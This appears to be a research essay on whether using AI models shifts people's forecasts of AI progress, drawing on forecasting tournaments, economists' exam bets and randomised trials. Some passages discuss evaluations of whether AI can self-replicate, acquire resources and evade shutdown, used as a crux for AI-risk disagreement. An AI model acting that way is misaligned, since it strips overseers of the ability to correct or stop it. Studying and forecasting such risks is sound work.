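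Superforecasters and experts differed little or not at all on three questions about how AI would score on benchmarks (standard tests) in 2030, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. They disagreed more about later years. The exposure hypothesis would be more attractive if they had disagreed mainly about what AI could do at the time or would do soon. Both groups could look at the same rising scores and disagree about whether they were a sign of general intelligence or just of systems getting better at tests. Using a model might influence that judgement, since talking to a system is one way to form an opinion about how general it is, but it would have to do more than correct a factual mistake about what the system can do.

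Hadshar reports a calculation that points in the same direction. It uses Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. When the researchers put the superforecasters' own forecasts of hardware prices, spending and software efficiency into the model, it gave about a 35% chance that enough computing power would be available by 2070. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.8%. The two numbers measure different things, and the calculation keeps Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is required. But the superforecasters seem to have either rejected those assumptions or thought that something other than computing power would hold AI back. Some of them doubted that existing methods could ever lead to AGI, and a few weeks of using a good enough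 model might have weakened that doubt.

In October 2022, the tournament's participants had no model like ChatGPT to try, so their forecasts provide limited evidence about the effect of using today's frontier models. But the lack of such a model doesn't explain why the superforecasters were so far from everyone else. Metaculus forecasters hadn't seen ChatGPT either, and their dates were 20 to 32 years earlier than the superforecasters'. When the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters expected a weaker form of AGI in 2028 and a stronger one in 2040. Hadshar places the XPT's advanced AI somewhere between the two in difficulty.

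The survey after the tournament ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants probably answered before ChatGPT's release and others after it. Splitting the 78 superforecasters' answers by date would have given a rough indication of whether the release affected their answers. Hadshar mentions the timing but reports the answers together.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and that they mostly did not want to change their minds. By then they would have had a hard time avoiding chatbots altogether. This is a small piece of evidence, though, and the blog was discussing forecasts of catastrophe, not dates for AGI.

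### How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about the next few years, so the institute could later check who had been right. It published the results in 2025 as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

Four of these questions were about what AI could do. Three of them were about performance on benchmarks: MATH has problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*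 gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on every question. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. These outcomes are far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. The evidence is therefore probably closer in weight to a single question, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, rather than the 65 to 1 they would get by multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent. That is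 enough to shift some trust towards the experts but not enough to dismiss the superforecasters.

The ranking is consistent with the exposure hypothesis, assuming AI experts had used the models more. The size of the experts' own errors is harder to explain. They gave the Olympiad result less than a one in eleven chance, so knowing the systems of 2022 well was not enough to foresee what the systems of 2025 would do. An afternoon with GPT-3 probably wouldn't have helped a superforecaster much on this question, because it was so bad at mathematics.

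Hands-on use could not have prevented some of the other mistakes either, such as the forecast of training costs, because chatting with a model doesn't reveal its company's training budget. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. According to a leak that Astral Codex Ten cites, GPT-4 had cost $63 million, and that figure was public by the summer of 2023.

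The climate questions suggest that the superforecasters' errors on AI may have come from a general tendency to expect slow technological change, rather than from any special ignorance of AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were less wrong because they expected slower change. They had also expected slower change than the experts on AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate.

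Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events or things that change slowly.

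The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is limited evidence about timelines, because the accuracy score covers hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the institute compared it with forecasts of catastrophe, not with dates for AGI. The score also wouldn't reveal whether a participant was excellent on AI and poor on everything else. The AI experts did better than the other group on the AI questions and also gave earlier dates, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

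The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will barely distinguish the two groups, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

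## The 2023 adversarial collaboration, held after GPT-4

After the tournament, some readers and participants suspected that the two sides had not converged because they had barely engaged with each other, or because the experts couldn't make a good case for worrying about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to test these suspicions. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, so the sceptics in this study could try a much stronger model than any available during the tournament.

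In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported that the two sides worked on this for eight weeks and ended almost as far apart as they had begun. The final version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The figures below come from the 2024 report.

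### Who took part and what they did

The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with.

The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the domain experts in this group, and this partly addressed the complaint about the tournament's experts. Several also had strong public records as forecasters.

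The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on advanced AI by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. Both groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for evidence that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

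The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had more to read, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. If either group had too little time to understand the other's views, it was the concerned participants.

### How little the risk forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

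The sceptics' forecasts showed no clear trend. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five of them raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them. Three of the six were responding to the news more than to the sceptics. They cited the way governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, and one of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

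Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Unlike the forecasters, some of those scholars had new results from joint studies to consider.

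### How much one answer would help

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Together they came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into short questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The organisers also asked for about an hour's work on each of four other questions, some of which were fuller versions of the short ones.

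For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate what each person ought to believe if it didn't happen. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ the event,

$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}$$

The crux that did the most to bring opponents together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the most helpful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

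Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a pair in the middle of the range, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

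If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it didn't, they would disagree less. To weigh the two cases, the researchers combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a 22.17% chance that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is then

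$$0.2217 \times 30.3 + 0.7783 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

percentage points, about one point less than before. The researchers' own figure is 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would survive the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months.

Most of the expected convergence would come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts if METR did not find the abilities. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found them, but gave only a 1% chance of that happening.

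### Poor engagement and missing information

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the groups had not engaged with each other properly, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they saw the world differently in ways that had little to do with AI.

A survey at the end tested engagement by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. The sceptics recognised their opponents' arguments that AI had progressed faster than most people expected and that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought killing everyone would be very hard.

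Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. They concede that understanding an argument may involve more than being able to summarise it, and that this deeper understanding could take longer to develop. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong. The organisers had also recruited sceptics who gave low forecasts in the tournament, so they probably left out anyone whom similar arguments had already persuaded.

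The survey also tested knowledge of arguments rather than knowledge of AI. Some sceptics admitted that they lacked the expertise to answer technical questions. Asked about the future price of computing power, Blake said he was "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". The researchers write that participants "did not get very much new evidence about what will happen with AI" from discussion and reading comments. The sceptics had heard the case for AI risk, but the study can't show how they would have responded to better evidence about AI itself.

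### What the sceptics expected by 2030

If sceptics were simply underestimating AI, they should have given lower probabilities than the concerned group for what it would soon be able to do, and on some questions they did. The table gives each group's median probability of each event happening by 2030, and the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Sceptics' risk if not |
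|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone in programming | 70% | 65% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five hit apps | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| AI can assemble a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| METR finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 0.10% |

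The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than their opponents about programming and twice as optimistic about mathematics, two areas where users can see how good a model is. They expected much less from robots and from AI acting on its own. The sceptics seem to have noticed what language models could do.

The sceptics also didn't think that progress in programming would tell them much about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude more generally that progress in many often-discussed AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Faster economic growth wasn't either. Most of the disagreement about 2100 remained no matter what the participants assumed would happen by 2030.

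Two things limit what can be concluded from these numbers. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect a large change in her forecast. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so nobody knows how the sceptics would react if several happened together.

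Participants were also bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but some later cut them substantially because policymakers had started paying attention. Answers could also depend on how long people thought about a question. When asked how likely a later catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group gave a median of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. So a sceptic who said in 2023 that an AI with brilliant programming skills wouldn't change her forecast might still have changed it after seeing one.

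### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The groups almost agreed on the question that most resembles a timeline. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that someone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, defined as AI that outperforms people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. AI would count as powerful if more than 60% of a panel of leading US economists agreed that it met this definition.

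The sceptics' figure is higher than the 74.8% chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave of Bostrom affirming by 2100 that AGI exists. The two figures come from different people and use different definitions of AGI, so the difference can't simply be attributed to GPT-4.

The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". The two groups nevertheless agreed almost exactly about powerful AI this century.

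The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought many important tasks might still need people even after AI could do more than 95% of human cognitive tasks, much as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones, and adoption to lag behind invention. They gave a 20.4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or governments agreed to hold it back.

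The date of 2450 is therefore a poor measure of how fast sceptics thought AI would improve, since someone could expect extremely capable AI in 2040 and still answer "never". A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the question is ambiguous. It isn't clear, for instance, whether AI has displaced humans if people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or if people gradually turn themselves into something artificial.

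The groups' forecasts were also closer together when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less extreme than extinction, such as AI halving the human population or making most people's lives very bad.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

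The sceptics thought there was about a 30% chance that AI would eventually do something terrible, compared with 40% for the people the organisers labelled concerned. (The medians in the table need not add up to 100%.) The two groups disagreed mainly about when this would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues list timelines among the main sources of disagreement, but they define these as the time until AI far surpasses people in every relevant domain and becomes able to threaten them, a much more demanding target than AGI.

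The two groups disagreed sharply about the chance of faster economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%.

The researchers trace some of these differences to general habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. If the median superforecaster in 2030 gave human extinction from AI at least a 5% chance, the median sceptic would raise their own forecast of catastrophe to 1%. If leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic wouldn't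 change their forecast, but the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%.

### What this means for the exposure hypothesis

Participants in the study read, forecast, debated and questioned experts, but none of the activities that Rosenberg and colleagues describe required them to use an AI model. The main text of the report doesn't compare participants who had used GPT-4 with those who hadn't. Some sceptics must have tried it, since it was the biggest AI story of that spring. But if the sceptics who used it every day changed their forecasts and the rest didn't, the group medians could easily hide the difference.

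The case against the exposure hypothesis is nevertheless serious. These sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk, could explain the other side's arguments, expected a great deal from AI programmers and thought powerful AI was very likely this century, yet they barely changed their forecasts. Ignorance was probably not the main thing separating them from the concerned group. Their stated reasons for doubt were about robots, slow adoption, human precautions and whether an AI would have any motive to kill people, and an afternoon with GPT-4 would have taught them little about these.

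This argument is stronger for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. The organisers asked for the chance of powerful AI by 2100, not the year it would arrive, and two people can agree on 90% by 2100 while one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2085. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report before-and-after AGI dates, so we can't tell whether the sceptics' timelines changed during the project.

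A date could also have moved far without much effect on the forecasts they did collect. Suppose a sceptic thinks powerful AI will arrive in 2070 and carry the same tiny risk of catastrophe every year after that. Her 0.10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 covers 30 years. If she moves the date to 2064 because of GPT-4, the risk covers 36 years and rises to 0.12%, which is the sceptics' final median. Even a shift to 2040 would only take her to 0.20%. In a group whose final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a change of this size would be easy to miss.

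Still, the sceptics' risk forecasts depended partly on timing. One sceptic, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. The median sceptic would have halved their forecast to 0.05% if corporate investment in AI collapsed to a quarter of its 2021 level. If most of the group had decided in April 2023 that AI was coming decades sooner than they had thought, more than five of the 11 would probably have raised their forecasts. The result is therefore weak evidence against a large shift in dates and almost no evidence against a shift of a few years.

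The finding that most favours the exposure hypothesis is that the sceptics distrusted theory but said they would respond to demonstrations. Gus thought recent AI advances seemed "domain limited" and that going beyond pattern matching would take new conceptual breakthroughs. Two sceptics said in follow-up interviews that they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do, because they expected limited gains from training on text. Using a later model that far exceeded what they expected from training on text might have changed their minds about those limits in a way that Karnofsky's essays could not.

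However, the demonstrations the sceptics said would worry them most were of AI behaving dangerously, such as copying itself and evading shutdown or interfering in an election. Ordinary users don't see a model do these things, so they would have to read about them in a report by METR or someone else and decide whether to believe it.

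## What happened when people tried the models, 2023 to 2026

Neither of the Forecasting Research Institute's early studies can show what happened to a person's forecast after they used a model. The economist Bryan Caplan left a much better record in 2023 by writing down what he expected, grading two successive models on his own exams, and publishing the grades along with what he then believed.

### Bryan Caplan's exam

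By the end of 2022, Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason University, was frequently emailing him praise for ChatGPT. Another colleague, Alex Tabarrok, assured him that existing AI could already outperform most of their economics students. Caplan wasn't convinced and predicted that ChatGPT would earn a C-, the grade he normally gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them.

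In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labour economics, which was his first serious trial of a model. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he reported a score of 31 out of 100. He liked that it would attempt any question but otherwise found it only a little amazing. The test lowered his opinion of AI and reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts were cherry-picking its best output. He considered an exam he had graded himself "more reliable and informative than all of the fan posts" he had seen.

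Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at the institute Epoch AI, bet that Caplan was wrong. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each and grade its answers as he would a student's. If it earned an A or A- on at least five, Barnett would win $500; otherwise Caplan would. Barnett paid in advance and could appeal to Tabarrok if he thought the grading unfair. Caplan relied more on history than on the exam, since he thought that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. The excitement about AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

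GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

| Question | Maximum | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of blackouts on the demand for labour | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Paul Krugman's view of productivity and job losses | 10 | 2 | 10 |
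| Effect of licensing on mechanics' wages | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Steven Landsburg's view of who gains from open borders | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Credit markets and the decision to stay in education | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Intelligence and the expected return to college | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| Immigration and American workers' productivity | 20 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 31 | 73 |

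GPT-4 got full marks on the two questions about what another economist had argued. It did worst on the questions about mechanics' wages and credit markets, where it had to work through an economic argument by itself. It got the true-or-false part of both wrong. But it had improved on every question in a few months.

Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he admitted. He didn't concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15% and said he could win only through luck.

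If each exam in 2029 had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As out of six would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. On that assumption, a single graded exam raised Caplan's estimate of Barnett's chance of winning from that to 85% or 90%. The exams aren't really independent, since an AI good enough for one A would probably get others, so his earlier estimate may have been higher, but the change was still very large.

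Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had seen his January post, which included the model answers. Friends who knew the subject told him that GPT-4 had no new training data, but he wanted a better check. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan 2023), he used an exam from a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the best result in the class. Caplan called it "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who refused to believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds.

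This is a strong case of firsthand evidence changing someone's mind, because people Caplan knew well had already given him the information and the arguments without persuading him. The grading wasn't blind, but he had bet money and publicly predicted that AI would do badly, so any bias probably went against GPT-4. Caplan didn't use the model himself, though. Gray ran both GPT-4 tests, and Caplan only marked the answers. Judging the work by a standard he trusted seems to be what changed his mind. He also saw results from two models a few months apart, so the second exam gave him evidence of how fast AI was improving as well as how good it was.

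Caplan's view of the economy hardly changed. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, conceded that Barnett would probably win the first bet and then made another against him, this time on whether world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. If it does, Caplan will pay the value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 in July 2023, and if it doesn't, he will receive the value of $500. These terms favour him as long as the chance of such growth is below 20%. He argued that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, and asked how output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. (The bet only requires growth of 30%.)

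Caplan later made a similar bet with Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had read. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half that level, and Caplan wins $1,000 otherwise. Quadrupling in 20 years would take average growth of about 7% a year. Caplan still expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect.

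GPT-4 had removed his doubts that AI could do undergraduate economics, but his doubts about growth had never depended on that. None of his bets gives a date for AGI, so we can't say how much his AGI timeline changed. His closest forecast was a schedule for exam grades, and AI earned an A about six years ahead of it.

### Another economist's exam

The week Caplan declared himself convinced, Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, came to the opposite conclusion. He gave ChatGPT questions from the final exams of his second-year course, and it scored zero out of 90. In *ChatGPT fails economics* (The Big Questions, 2023), he wrote that he was a little surprised, since he had expected it to get at least a few things right.

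Several commenters told Landsburg to try the newer model, GPT-4, and one with a subscription gave it the exam for him. It got four points, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Landsburg thought his students could stop worrying that AI would make their hard-won skills worthless.

Both economists graded GPT-4 on their own undergraduate questions in early April 2023, using exams worth 90 points. Caplan gave it 74 and the other gave it 4, most likely because the exams rewarded different things. Several of Caplan's questions asked what he or another author had argued, which suits a model trained on enormous amounts of text. The model did much worse on his midterm when it had to reason from supply and demand. Caplan may also be a more generous grader.

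If most economists had run such a test that week, some would have become much more optimistic about AI and others less optimistic, so the average effect on their forecasts could have been small even if almost everyone had learned something. The effect would also have depended on the model. Landsburg's test suggested almost no progress from ChatGPT to GPT-4, whereas Caplan's suggested a large improvement.

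### Regular users in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools from language models to help produce his show. The experience lengthened his timelines. The models did many of the tasks fairly well, but he couldn't teach them to improve as he would a human assistant, because they kept nothing from one session to the next. Patel gave even odds of AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032, which is still early by the standards of the 2022 superforecasters.

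Patel's interviews helped shape the industry's mood that autumn. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls guests arguing that AI wouldn't be able to do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or learned continually. Andrej Karpathy, one of the doubters, called AI agents slop in October 2025 and said it would take another decade to make them work. He had co-founded OpenAI, so his doubts can't have come from a lack of exposure to AI.

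Two months later Karpathy tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He compared the change in his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake. Wiblin credits Claude Opus 4.5 with the breakthrough and says tens of thousands of programmers reacted similarly that December. So even an expert can change his mind about current AI after using a new model. But the remarks Wiblin quotes are about programming, so they don't show whether Karpathy changed his AGI date.

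These sudden reactions are also weak evidence that AI improved suddenly. Wiblin suggests that models had become slightly less likely to fail at each step of a long job, until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.7% of the time will finish 74%. A programmer who tried both would find the first useless and the second useful, even if the error rate had been falling at the same pace for years.

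Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks, fits this explanation. It had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024, well before the mood changed. Wiblin also warns that enthusiasm for AI has swung up and down since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology. A forecaster who relied on what programmers were saying would have lengthened her timeline in October and shortened it in December, although the index's trend was much the same in both months.

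The economist Noah Smith changed his mind about AI's risks rather than its timeline. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he argued that language models were no threat to humanity because they could only talk. Three years later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* on his blog Noahpinion, he wrote that he should have foreseen that they would write and run software, since code is just another language. He was now losing sleep over the possibility that a terrorist could use AI to design viruses.

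Smith had clearly been using the models, and quotes GPT-5.2's answers on biological risk at some length. But he attributes his change of mind to the arrival of AI coding in general, not to anything he did with a model himself. He still thought that AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years, and that a robot uprising was not an immediate danger. Personal accounts like his can also be affected by the writer's mood. When readers asked why another of his recent posts was so gloomy, he said his rabbit had been ill.

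Economists continued to bet against explosive growth in 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that the economist Benjamin Moll and others agreed in August, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 that it won't. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will. The optimists accepted the same four-to-one odds as in Caplan's 2023 bet with Barnett. They have about seven years to win instead of nearly 20, but the growth rate they need is half as high.

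In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok writes that he would side with Moll. Tabarrok had thought in 2022 that AI was already better at economics than most of his students. He was right about AI's abilities before Caplan was, yet after nearly four years of much stronger models he still didn't expect explosive growth. Neither he nor Moll gives an AGI date here, and we can't tell from the terms of the bet how much Moll uses AI. But Tabarrok holds the same position Caplan did after GPT-4, and unlike Caplan, he didn't first have to be convinced that AI was capable.

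### How much the individual cases prove

These cases show that working with a model, or grading its work, can change what an intelligent and well-informed person believes about AI, in either direction. They don't show how often this happens, because we only hear from people who had something to write about. An economist who tried GPT-4, found it about as good as she expected and kept her forecast would have had little reason to write about it.

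If 5,000 economists had tried GPT-4 in its first year and 2% of them had greatly shortened their timelines, there could have been 100 accounts of such changes. A reader who saw a dozen of them might think that use changes most people's minds, but the accounts would look the same whether the true figure was 2% or 60%.

It's also hard to know why someone's views changed. Someone who starts using an agent in December 2025 is probably also reading about agents, talking to colleagues who use them and watching AI companies' revenue grow. Caplan's case is unusually informative because he recorded his expectations and had already dismissed what his colleagues told him. For most people, we have only their recollection of why they changed their minds. A trial that gives a model to some participants and not to others solves both problems, because it includes people whose views stay the same and both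 groups see the same news.

### Noy and Zhang's trial of ChatGPT

The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an early trial of this kind and published it in 2023 as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 professionals with college degrees, including marketers, consultants and managers, and gave each two short writing tasks typical of their occupation. Between the tasks, they introduced a randomly chosen half to ChatGPT. On the second task, this group finished about 40% faster than the other half, and experienced members of the same occupations rated the quality of its work about 18% higher.

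Noy and Zhang also asked about attitudes. People who had used ChatGPT became both more worried and more excited about automation than those who hadn't. Two weeks later, they were about twice as likely to be using it in their real jobs.

This is good causal evidence that brief use can change what people think of AI, even with a model as weak as the first ChatGPT. But a person can become more worried about her job because she has learned that AI writes good press releases, without changing her forecast of when it will match people at most cognitive work. Worry and excitement about AI can also rise simply because the subject has become more vivid.

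The trial compared people who used ChatGPT with people who didn't. It had no group that read an accurate account of what ChatGPT could do instead of using it, so the effect may have come from the information rather than from hands-on use. Participants may also have answered differently because the researchers had just shown them that ChatGPT was useful for the kind of task they were being paid to do.

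### The paper that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to provide much stronger evidence. It described the randomised introduction of an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists at a large American company. Toner-Rodgers claimed that working with the tool nearly doubled the scientists' belief that AI could make them more productive, while their concern about losing their jobs stayed the same. He concluded that hands-on experience could meaningfully influence views on AI, which is very close to the exposure hypothesis.

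In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT, where Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site. Because of student privacy rules, MIT didn't describe the evidence behind this decision in its statement, *Assuring an accurate research record*.

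The paper's findings, including the one about beliefs, should therefore not be used as evidence. Older reviews of research on AI and work are worth checking for these findings, because the paper attracted a lot of attention in the months before MIT's announcement.

### METR's trial with software developers

Using AI can improve people's forecasts only if they can tell how well it is doing. METR tested this almost by accident in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time.

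| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the results | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, before the results | 38% less |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers thought AI had reduced the time their work took by a fifth, when it had actually increased it by about that much. Their forecast before the trial was off by 43 percentage points, and after weeks of using AI on their own work, their estimate was still off by 39. This is a reason for caution when asking heavy users how much AI helps, since the developers were experts in the task and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

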